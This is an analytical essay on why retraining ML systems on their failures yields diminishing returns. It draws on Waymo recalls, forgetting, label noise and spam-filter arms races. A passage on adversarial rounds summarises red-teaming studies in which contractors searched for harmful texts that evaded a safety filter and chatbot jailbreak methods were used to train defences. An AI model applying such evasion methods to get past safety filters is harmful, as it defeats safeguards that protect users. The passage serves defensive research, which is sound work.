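The first fix may have been incomplete because the problem had more than one cause. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onward, and that Austin's count began in the first week of classes in August. Both counts start before the faulty release reached most of the fleet. If some of those early violations had another cause, such as failing to recognise the lights, undoing the damage from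 the August release would not have stopped them.

The case is also limited evidence about training data. The recall report describes a change in what the car prioritizes but doesn't specify whether Waymo retrained anything to achieve it. Only the data collection with Austin's school district was clearly an attempt to fix the system with data, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison for it.

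An Austin police official suggested judging Waymo by a different standard, which is whether a driver repeats a violation. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. A fleet will always look bad compared with one person because it meets far more buses, and Waymo told a local station that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Still, the official's standard is close to the goal of a data engine, which is for every car to learn from one car's mistake.

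### Floods and closed freeways

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern failures that became visible as the cars drove in more places. In April an unoccupied car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes only an interim remedy, which keeps the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is high.

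This kind of restriction needs no new training data, but it depends on predicting the flood. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that on 20 May another unoccupied car got stuck in a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo halted service there and in three Texas cities. The fifth city, San Antonio, had been without service since late April. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the Atlanta street had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory.

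The other recall concerns construction zones on freeways. Waymo began running driverless cars on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way.

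NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the May failures may have occurred because the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, all driverless vehicles had new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the vehicle when it detected a possible one.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state's motor vehicle department noted that the incursions had recurred after corrective action (CBS News, 2026, *California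 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before freeway driving exposed it. Thirteen cars failed on only three dates in April and May. They ran much the same software, so a closure that caused one car to fail was likely to cause the next to fail too. A growth model that treats failures as independent would give those 13 events too much weight.

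The label "construction zone" also covers errors that need different repairs. Better information about planned closures can stop a car from taking a closed ramp in Phoenix, but it may not help a car that detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else.

### Data that miss the cause

A wrong or partial diagnosis limits how many failures new data can remove. Suppose a car passes school buses for three equally common reasons: it misreads the lights, it wrongly classifies itself as blocking the bus, or a remote worker gives it a wrong answer. Ten thousand new pictures of flashing lights can remove at most a third of the failures, even if the car never misreads the lights again. In reliability growth terms, the fix effectiveness for "passing school buses" is at most 0.33.

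Training pictures can show the right kind of object and still differ from what the car encounters on the road. For example, engineers might film mannequins on a closed track to teach a detector to recognize people lying in the road. The detector could learn to respond to the track's clean asphalt or the mannequins' stiff limbs. Its miss rate might then fall from 60% to 5% on new pictures from the same track but only to 45% on real people, and a test set filmed on the track would not reveal the difference.

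One check that takes little effort is to train a second classifier to distinguish the staged pictures from pictures taken on the road. If the classifier separates them easily, the detector can too, and the detector may have learned a response that works only on the track. Passing the check doesn't rule this out, because the classifier may miss a difference that the detector uses.

### How new training damages old behaviour

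Retraining on new examples can make a network worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. A short calculation shows when to expect it. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new examples, which is the direction in parameter space that increases this loss fastest. A training step moves the parameters θ a small distance against it, to θ − η g_new, where η is the step size. The loss on the old examples then becomes approximately

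L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the old cases improve too, which is how pictures of people on the ground might also help with fallen cyclists. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the old cases get worse.

Replay, the usual countermeasure, mixes old examples into the new training. If the old examples have weight λ, the step follows g_new + λ g_old, and the old loss changes by

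−η (g_old · g_new + λ |g_old|²).

The loss on the old examples doesn't rise as long as the replay weight λ is at least −(g_old · g_new)/|g_old|², where g_old and g_new are the loss gradients on the old and new examples. If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.3, a weight of 0.3 is enough. The more the new examples conflict with the old ones, the more replay is needed, and the more slowly the network learns the new examples.

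This protects only the average over the old examples. If people under tarpaulins appear in one in 100,000 of the replayed pictures, those pictures hardly affect g_old, and an earlier fix for them can disappear while the average stays the same. Engineers can replay such pictures more often, but then every past fix needs a reserved share of all future training.

### Negative flips

Overall accuracy can rise while an update breaks many cases that used to work. Let P be the share of test cases that the update corrects and N the share of negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Then

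new error = old error − P + N.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) measured N for image classifiers. Replacing a small network with a larger one on ImageNet cut the error from about 30% to 25%, but roughly 4% of the pictures were negative flips. The update must therefore have corrected about 9% of the pictures, so it broke nearly one for every two it fixed. This update changed the network's design, whereas a data engine often keeps the design and changes the data. But retraining the same design on the same data from a different random start also changes some answers.

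In a self-driving car, the errors an update introduces may be more serious than the ones it fixes. An update that detects nine additional distant pedestrians but misses four close ones that the old version detected has a lower miss rate, yet may well be more dangerous. People who work with a system also adapt to its known weaknesses. A safety driver who knows that the old software often failed at one junction will be ready for it there, but unprepared for a new failure elsewhere.

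The school-bus failure began in much the same way. The August release changed how the software predicts the behavior of other road users, and cars that had waited for school buses began to drive on. The features that caused the failure predated the release, so testing either the new prediction method or the old features alone might have missed the problem.

### When one shortcut replaces another

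A shortcut is a clue that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the answer right. Suppose a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95% of the city cars stand in front of buildings and 95% have a fire hydrant beside them, while the country cars have fields and cows. The network can score well by using these clues, without learning much about cars.

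Engineers who notice the first shortcut might add pictures of city cars in fields and country cars in front of buildings. The background then no longer predicts the answer, but the hydrant still does, and the network can reduce its loss more easily by relying on the hydrant than by learning the shapes of cars. As a result, it fails less often on pictures with unusual backgrounds but more often on pictures with unusual objects.

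Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a similar dataset for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and found that methods for suppressing one shortcut often made networks rely more on the other. They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many networks trained on ImageNet use a watermark in Chinese characters as evidence that a picture shows a carton, because such watermarks are common in that class.

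Their remedy trains several final layers on the same features, each for a different kind of change to the image, and the network then selects among them. This reduced reliance on several shortcuts at once, but engineers have to know the kinds of change in advance, and a fleet's engineers usually discover a shortcut only after it has caused a failure.

A falling count for one named failure is therefore weak evidence that a data engine is making progress. If adding night-time pictures of people on the ground teaches a detector to look for reflective clothing, the count for "person on the ground at night" will fall even though people in dark clothes are no safer. Engineers would have to vary clothing, lighting and background independently to notice this.

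### Many rounds of repair

Few experiments repeat data fixes for long enough to show whether the benefits last. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 20 rounds of fixes. The model had to decide whether a paragraph supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. In each round, people wrote examples meant to fool the current model, and the researchers retrained it on them. For comparison, other people wrote examples without trying to fool a model.

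On a test set written by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the ordinary ones. At a learning exponent of 0.3, the same reduction would take about 2.7 times as much ordinary data, and at 0.1 about 20 times as much. Earlier studies with one to three rounds had fixed particular kinds of error without reliably improving performance on other tests. Wallace and colleagues think many rounds help because together they cover more of what the task requires. But they used only a small set of paragraphs, so 20 rounds could cover a much larger share of their task than of all the situations on a road.

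In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) targeted a much rarer failure. They trained a filter to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Without the filter, about 2.4% of continuations on ordinary prompts were unsafe. Their baseline filter, with a very cautious threshold, lowered this to about 0.003%. Contractors then searched for unsafe texts that the filter missed, some of them using a tool that suggested changes, and the researchers retrained the filter on what they found.

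After this training, contractors took twice as long to find a failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The failure rate on ordinary text did not measurably change. That rate was 0.003%, so a sample of 100,000 texts would contain about three failures, too few to tell whether a repair had halved the rate. The large reduction had come from ordinary training and the cautious threshold, before the adversarial rounds began. The team later said that it had fallen well short of its aim of a filter with no detectable failures, and that some flagrant failures remained.

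Later work on chatbots found that a fix can generalize further when software generates variations of each example. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues took one example of each known method for getting a chatbot to produce harmful answers, had a language model generate many variations, and trained a filter on them. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed from the training examples, the factor was more than 15. The second reduction is still large for so few examples, but it is much smaller than a test on familiar attacks would suggest.

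None of these language experiments rules out the instability that *World Engine*'s smaller planner showed after several rounds, especially in a model that must retain thousands of fixes at once.

### The cost of preventing regressions

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that every new version has to pass. It works well for failures that engineers already know about, but an update can break any case that the old model got right, and the suite holds only a tiny sample of those. If an update breaks one in 10,000 ordinary cases, a random suite of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the broken ones. It takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the update breaks one case in a million, it takes about three million, and someone has to know the right answer for each.

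Developers also tune their models until they pass the test suite, so a suite they use for years becomes less representative of what the cars will encounter. Hiding some cases from developers slows this down, but the hidden cases eventually need replacing because developers learn something about them from each decision to release or reject a version.

Some methods try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues add a penalty for differing from the old model, with extra weight on the examples the old model got right:

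loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β c_i) × D_i.

Here D_i measures how far the two models' outputs differ on example i, and c_i is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old model's correct answers but limits how much the new model can improve. It can also preserve an answer that the old model got right through a shortcut. Using an ensemble as the old model reduced negative flips further without lowering the new model's accuracy, but this required training and running several networks.

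Another method mixes the two models' parameters after training:

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new.

Engineers try several values of α between 0 and 1 and choose one that keeps most of the improvement on the repaired task without losing much accuracy on others. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested this on CLIP in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks where CLIP had performed badly, and stayed within one point of the original on ImageNet. The method adds almost no training compute. But ImageNet's test set has 1,000 equally common classes, so a model could lose one point by failing completely on ten classes it used to recognise perfectly.

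These checks take time, and meanwhile the fleet either keeps driving with the known fault or stops driving where the fault matters. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix 18 days after deciding on it, and kept its cars running on school days in the interim. For the freeway failures, it restricted driving before repairing the software, which protected road workers but stopped the cars from gathering driverless experience on the roads where they had failed.

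## Label errors and ambiguity as limits on measured and real improvement

Engineers test a retrained detector by comparing its outputs with labels. Some of those labels are wrong, and some images are too ambiguous for anyone to label correctly. Wrong labels and ambiguous images can both flatten a learning curve, but only some of them make the car less safe.

| Problem | Effect on the model | Effect on the measured error |
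|---|---|---|
| No single right answer | Sets a true floor | Adds errors that nobody can remove |
| Random errors in training labels | Raises the amount of data needed | Falls more slowly as data grows |
| Systematic errors in training labels | Teaches the wrong answer | Looks too good if the test labels share the mistake |
| Random errors in test labels | None | Hides progress |

### Cases with no right answer

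Suppose a dark shape 80 metres away is a person in 30% of the pictures that look like this, and a rubbish bag in the rest. If p(x) is the chance that picture x shows a person, the lowest error rate that any yes-or-no detector can reach is

floor = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

where E is the average over all pictures. The best guess for the dark shape is "bag", which is wrong 30% of the time. If such shapes make up 1% of all pictures, they add 0.3 percentage points to the floor in the learning curve.

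Sometimes the correct label is ambiguous even though the picture is clear. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dataset also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In that study, five people rated each picture for which the predictions of a group of models did not all match the original label. About 29% of the pictures with new labels showed several objects, or one object that fitted two class names.

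Even a model that recognised everything in a picture with several objects would have to guess which name the annotators had picked. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and such a model would match the label about 30% of the time. Two real models scored 71%, so they must have learned which of several correct names the annotators preferred. An error rate below the apparent floor can therefore be a sign that a model has learned its annotators' habits.

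### Random errors in training labels

With two classes, flipping each label with probability h has the same effect as keeping a share 1 − 2h of the labels and replacing the rest with coin tosses. The coin tosses cancel out on average, but they weaken the signal by a factor of 1 − 2h. Detecting a signal half as strong against the same random variation takes four times as much data, so the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about

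1/(1 − 2h)².

This factor is 1.13 when h is 3%, 1.6 when it is 10% and 25 when it is 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, derived how many examples are enough for a learner that picks the rule that disagrees least often with the labels, and that number includes this factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no learner can avoid the factor in the worst case, even on a quantum computer.

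Neural networks behave much as the formula predicts. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were then right, compared with about 10 if every label had been random, but the best network still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly.

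Noisier labels required more data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 reliable labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The whole training set therefore grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. That is close to the square of the factor by which the share of reliable labels fell (from 1/11 to 1/51), which is about 21.

A car needs far more than 90% accuracy, but random label errors don't seem to stop models from improving at higher accuracies either. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the lowest possible error as the amount of training data grows. With K classes, this holds if the label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels.

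### Errors that follow a pattern

Real annotators make some mistakes more often than others. Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favoured particular classes, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes a similar theoretical condition, in which the error rate may vary between kinds of case but must stay below one half for every kind.

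Suppose annotators overlook 60% of people lying under tarpaulins. A network trained on enough of these pictures will learn to give such people a score of about 0.4. If the car reacts only to scores above 0.5, it will miss all of them, and more data labeled the same way will only bring the score closer to 0.4. If such people appear in one picture in 10,000, the labeling mistakes affect 0.006% of pictures, so 99.99% label accuracy does not guarantee usable labels for a rare case.

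Diochnos presents a theorem that if an adversary can replace a fraction η of the training examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). The proof uses a case that occurs with probability ε. The adversary replaces training examples with mislabeled copies of this case until they are as common as the correctly labeled ones, so the algorithm has no way to determine which label is right. For a case that occurs once in 10,000 examples, replacing about one example in 10,000 is enough. Annotators who all misunderstand the same rare case have a similar effect.

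Wrong labels can also outnumber correct ones in a rare class. If a class occurs once in 10,000 pictures, and annotators wrongly assign it to one picture in 1,000, a million pictures will contain 100 true examples and about 1,000 false ones. A network with enough data can still learn the class if the errors are random, because no particular kind of ordinary picture often has the wrong label. But if most of the false examples are rubbish bags labelled as people, the network learns to treat bags as people.

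Some remedies for rare classes worsen the effect of label errors. Showing the network a rare class more often also repeats the examples wrongly labelled as belonging to it. Feldman showed that memorising one-off examples is worthwhile on long-tailed data, but this also means memorising those that are mislabelled.

Even scattered label errors in a test set can badly distort the result for a rare class. Suppose a set of a million pictures contains 100 real members of the class, and annotators wrongly label another 1,000 pictures as members. A perfect detector would reject those 1,000 and so appear to miss 91% of the class. To keep false members below a tenth of the labelled class, annotators could make this mistake no more than about once in 90,000 pictures.

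### How wrong test labels hide progress

Let e be the model's true error rate, and let h now be the share of wrong labels in a two-class test set. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if their mistakes are independent,

measured error = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e) = e + h − 2eh.

The table assumes that h is 3%.

| True error | Measured error | Apparent errors that are real |
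|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 78% |
| 1% | 3.94% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.09% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3.01% | 0.3% |

Reducing a model's real error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers its measured error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If engineers tested the old and new versions on separate random sets of pictures, they would need more than 300,000 in each set to distinguish that change from chance. Testing both versions on the same pictures works much better, because each wrong label usually counts against both. Engineers can then look only at the pictures on which the two versions disagree.

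The last column matters more for a data engine that finds failures by comparing the model with its labels. Reviewers have to check about 32 apparent errors to find one real one when the true error rate is 0.1%, and about 310 when it is 0.01%. Bad labels can therefore be part of the reason each improvement takes more work, even if the model learns as readily as before.

The formula fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives bounds on the true error for cases where the model's mistakes and the annotators' mistakes are related. With two classes and no assumption about how the mistakes are related, a measured error of 3% and a label error rate of 3% are consistent with any true error from 0% to 6%.

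Users' spam labels can be good enough to train an email filter but not to test one. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that these labels contain more errors than the best filters make, including filters trained on the same labels.

### What audits have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example selected for review. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for sketches.

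The figure for ImageNet was about 6%, but experts also found problems in 16% of a sample of unflagged pictures, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. In about half of that 20%, the given label was right but so was another. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label.

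EVA-02, a strong model trained on ImageNet, scored about 91% with both the old and new labels, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new ones. Although EVA-02 was much better overall, it chose the valid label less often than GPT-5.4 (36% versus 46%) when a picture had only one valid label and the original label was wrong. This suggests that EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. However, the annotators saw suggestions from other AI models, which may have influenced the new labels.

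Many of the remaining errors are real. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five experts reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image classifier made on part of ImageNet. In 298 cases, the model's answer was correct, the right answer was unclear or the label was faulty. About 41% of the other 378 were errors that a person would find obvious, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle.

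Language models show the same mixture. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They checked every question that at least one of several models got wrong, corrected errors in the answer key and removed badly written questions. The table gives the average number of errors per model.

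| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. But the label noise had helped to hide patterns in the remaining errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A developer who had dismissed the last few percent of errors as bad labels would have missed this pattern.

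Removing ambiguous questions makes for a cleaner test, but a car can't remove ambiguous scenes from the road.

### Audits of driving labels

The most common label error in driving data seems to be an object with no box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday photographs. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of KITTI's extra objects were tiny or lay in areas marked to be ignored in the original labels. KITTI's original labels missed only 961 objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators could clearly identify, equal to 2.4% of the original total.

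The missing boxes changed which detector looked better. RT-DETR, which had been trained on KITTI, fell from an average precision of 78.5 to 27.3 under the new labels. Grounding DINO, a text-guided detector that had not been trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR had probably learned to ignore the kinds of object that KITTI's annotators left out, while Grounding DINO had been penalized for detecting them.

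*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) counts 228 pedestrians whom KITTI's annotators missed entirely and 156 with inaccurate boxes.

Automatic labelling can produce the same one-sided errors. For *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam video, one of the researchers checked a detector's boxes on 480 frames. The researcher judged all 1,296 boxes correct but found that the detector had missed 423 objects, about a quarter of the total. The researcher saw the boxes before judging them and may have accepted some too readily. Training the next detector on labels like these would teach it to miss the same kinds of objects.

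Three-dimensional labels can also be misplaced because a car's sensors record a moving object at slightly different times and therefore in different places. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. A planner trained on such boxes could learn the wrong distance to a car that is about to cut in.

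### What it costs to lower each limit

Engineers can fix bad test labels directly by relabelling the pictures. In the ImageNet audit, experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each picture, and crowd workers spent 5 seconds. At the experts' pace, one person would need about 1,860 hours to check 100,000 test pictures. Checking only the roughly 3,090 apparent errors of a model with a true error of 0.1% would take 58 hours. This would miss pictures where the model repeats the annotators' mistake, so engineers should also check a random sample.

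Software for finding label errors saves less time than one might hope. Penquitt and colleagues tested several programs, including some that had done well on artificial mistakes, and none beat sorting the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. On Cityscapes, at the setting that best balanced finding errors against avoiding false alarms, sorting found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of the boxes it flagged were real errors.

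Relabelling can also change what counts as an error. In Volkov and colleagues' project, seven trained annotators revised the class definitions and instructions throughout, then began a second pass. When GPT-4o disagreed with them on difficult images, they accepted its answer about half the time, so the work needed both the annotators and the model.

A majority vote among a few annotators removes most independent mistakes. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a vote of five 0.9%. For training on common cases, however, five labels per picture are poor value, because the formula for random errors implies that training on about 1.6 times as many pictures with one label each would work as well as training on clean labels. Extra annotators are worth paying for in test sets, where errors don't average out, and for rare cases, where more pictures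 may not exist.

Majority voting amplifies mistakes that most annotators make. If each of five annotators independently overlooks a person under a tarpaulin 60% of the time, a majority vote overlooks the person 68% of the time. It is better to let each annotator add whatever the others missed, which would reduce the miss rate to 22% after three independent passes. Penquitt and colleagues used this approach to find objects, then had at least 11 people judge what each object was. Their KITTI labels still lacked about 12% of visible objects.

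Better sensors can lower the true minimum error rate. A thermal camera might distinguish a person from a rubbish bag at 80 metres, but the company would have to fit one to every car and record new training data with it. Using later video frames for labelling, as Tesla did, costs less, but it gives the car no more information when it has to decide.

The remaining option is to change the task. For ImageNet, this means accepting any valid label, which makes new scores hard to compare with a decade of old ones. A car can estimate the chance that a shape is a person, instead of choosing between "person" and "bag", and slow down even when that chance is only 30%. It would then slow down for every person among those dark shapes, but also for seven bags for every three people.

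## Spam and abuse filtering: decades of retraining against opponents who adapt

Spammers adapt when a filter improves, whereas the wrong labels and unclear pictures that limit a detector don't change in response to its improvements. Email providers have run a kind of data engine for more than twenty years. Users report the spam that reaches them, the provider retrains its filter on the reports, and senders rewrite their messages until some get through again. Social networks do much the same with banned videos, threats and fake accounts, and some have published failure rates for years.

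### From word counts to neural networks

Around 2002, programmers began to popularise naive Bayes filters, which count how often each word occurs in spam and in good mail. The filter treats the words as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies them together:

P(spam | words) / P(good | words) = [P(spam) / P(good)] × Π P(word | spam) / P(word | good).

Suppose "refinance" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of good mail, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 20. "Meeting" occurs in 0.5% of spam and 5% of good mail, so it multiplies the odds by 0.1. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message with both words is spam are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

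A sender can get around this by writing "ref1nance". That word isn't in the filter's training data, so the filter ignores it, the chance falls to 9%, and the message gets through. Once enough users have reported such messages, the new spelling counts against the sender even more than the old one did, because it hardly ever appears in good mail. Retraining takes almost no time, because it only requires updating the filter's counts.

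The sender then tries another spelling or pads the message with innocent words such as "meeting". When users report the padded messages, the filter learns to treat "meeting" as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. A few real invitations that it used to deliver may then land in the spam folder, which makes them negative flips.

Modern filters use neural networks instead of word counts but still depend on the same loop. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) says that most of the company's automated systems continuously receive millions of data points from human reviews. A system acts without human review if it has high confidence that a video breaks the rules. Otherwise, a trained reviewer decides.

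YouTube also stores digital fingerprints of extremist videos it has removed. In 2024, it contributed more than 65,000 of these fingerprints to a database shared with other companies. A fingerprint catches near-identical copies of one video, much as deleting a faulty line of code ends one failure. A classifier retrained on the removed video may also catch new videos that resemble it.

### Why the failure rate can stop falling

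A simple model shows what happens when senders keep undoing the repairs. Let R be the share of spam that gets through. New evasions add to it at a rate u, and each day retraining removes a fraction k of what remains:

dR/dt = u − kR.

R stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at u/k. From a starting value R_0, it approaches that level as

R(t) = u/k + (R_0 − u/k) e^(−kt).

Suppose new evasions add 0.02 percentage points a day to the share of spam that a filter misses, and retraining removes the remaining misses at a rate of 10% a day. A new filter that starts by missing 5% of spam will miss 0.44% after a month and 0.21% after two, then stay at about 0.2% however long the company keeps retraining it. On a chart, its miss rate looks like a learning curve that has reached its floor.

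Doubling the speed of repair would halve the failure rate to 0.1%. If senders then developed evasions twice as fast, the rate would return to 0.2%. They may well do so, because many have no reason to change a message until the filter blocks it. In that case u rises along with k, and faster retraining reduces failures much less than the formula predicts.

If the company stopped retraining, k would be zero and the failure rate would rise by 0.02 points a day. It would reach 0.8% after a month and 7.5% after a year if senders kept up the same pace. This decay distinguishes an opponent from the other causes of a flat curve.

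| Cause of the flat curve | If retraining stops | What lowers the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or unclear inputs | It stays the same | Better labels or sensors |
| Rare cases | It stays the same | More exposure, at a slow rate |
| Opponents who adapt | It rises | Faster repair, or a filter that is harder to evade |

Engineers can measure the decay by keeping an old version of the filter running in the background on new mail, as Tesla did with new networks in shadow mode. How quickly its misses increase gives an estimate of u. Good mail changes too, but not to defeat the filter, so the growth in the old version's false alarms gives a rough idea of ordinary drift. Companies' published failure rates can't show either effect because the companies keep updating their filters.

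Independent tests of spam filters don't show how senders respond either. From 2005 to 2007, the US standards agency NIST ran a spam track at TREC, its conference series for testing search and filtering software. Filters processed stored mail in the order it had arrived and were given the correct label after classifying each message. This was a fair way to compare how quickly filters learned, and the mail did change over time. But the senders had written it before the test, so they couldn't react to the filters being tested.

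### Gmail's 99.9%

Google's figures for Gmail are hard to compare over time because they measure different things. In April 2013, Google said that user feedback helped Gmail filter out "well over 99%" of incoming spam (Google, 2013). Somanchi (2015) reported in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. By 2017, Google was quoting a catch rate of 99.9%, according to SPAMfighter's *Google Says Gmail Now Blocks 99.9% of Phishing and Spam Emails*.

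The share of an inbox that is spam depends on how much spam is sent as well as on the share the filter catches, so the two percentages are not comparable. If a user receives 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages, a filter that catches 99.9% of the spam lets one through, and the inbox is 0.1% spam. If the spam rises to 10,000 messages, the same filter still catches 99.9% of it but lets ten through, and the inbox is 1% spam.

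Google also relies on users to notice the errors. Its undated page *So much time, so little spam* defines false positives as good mail that users report as "Not spam". People seldom read their spam folders, so the filter probably misclassifies more good mail than they report. Cormack and Kołcz found that users' labels are also noisy.

Google later announced improvements to Gmail's spam filter without giving a new catch rate. In 2019 Gmail began blocking an extra 100 million spam messages a day with the help of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, according to TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail, adds AI spam detection*. In 2023 a small network called RETVec replaced the part of the filter that turns text into numbers. According to SecurityWeek, senders had been evading text filters with invisible characters, keyword stuffing and homoglyphs, characters that look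 alike to people but that a computer treats as different.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The catch rate was already above 99%, so the 38% must refer to harder messages or to some other measure. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* gives a more useful number, a fall of nearly 18% in missed spam. At a learning exponent of 0.3, a company would expect about the same fall from doubling its training data.

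RETVec deals with a whole family of evasions. Learning each misspelling separately raises k at best, but a filter that treats "refinance" and "ref1nance" as nearly the same word lowers u, because senders have to find a different kind of trick. But neither the 2019 nor the 2023 gain can be converted into a new catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Gmail's misses were still falling in 2026.

### YouTube's violative view rate

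YouTube has published a longer and more consistent series. Its violative view rate estimates the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, not counting spam. The table gives the rate for the fourth quarter of each year, from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Fourth quarter of | Violative view rate |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
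| 2021 | 0.12–0.14% |
| 2022 | 0.09–0.11% |
| 2023 | 0.11–0.12% |
| 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

The rate fell by 63% in the first year and by 66% over the next six years. It fell in steps, staying between 0.15% and 0.21% for two years, halving between the second and third quarters of 2021, and then staying between 0.08% and 0.14% until the end of 2024. Google (2025) still put it at around 0.1% in August, and told European regulators that keeping it that low takes significant investment. The steady-state model predicts this pattern, although several other causes could produce the same curve.

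Reviewer error is one of them. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable video in 2,000 as breaking the rules, those mistakes would make up half of a measured rate of 0.1%. Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), he called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he didn't assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data.

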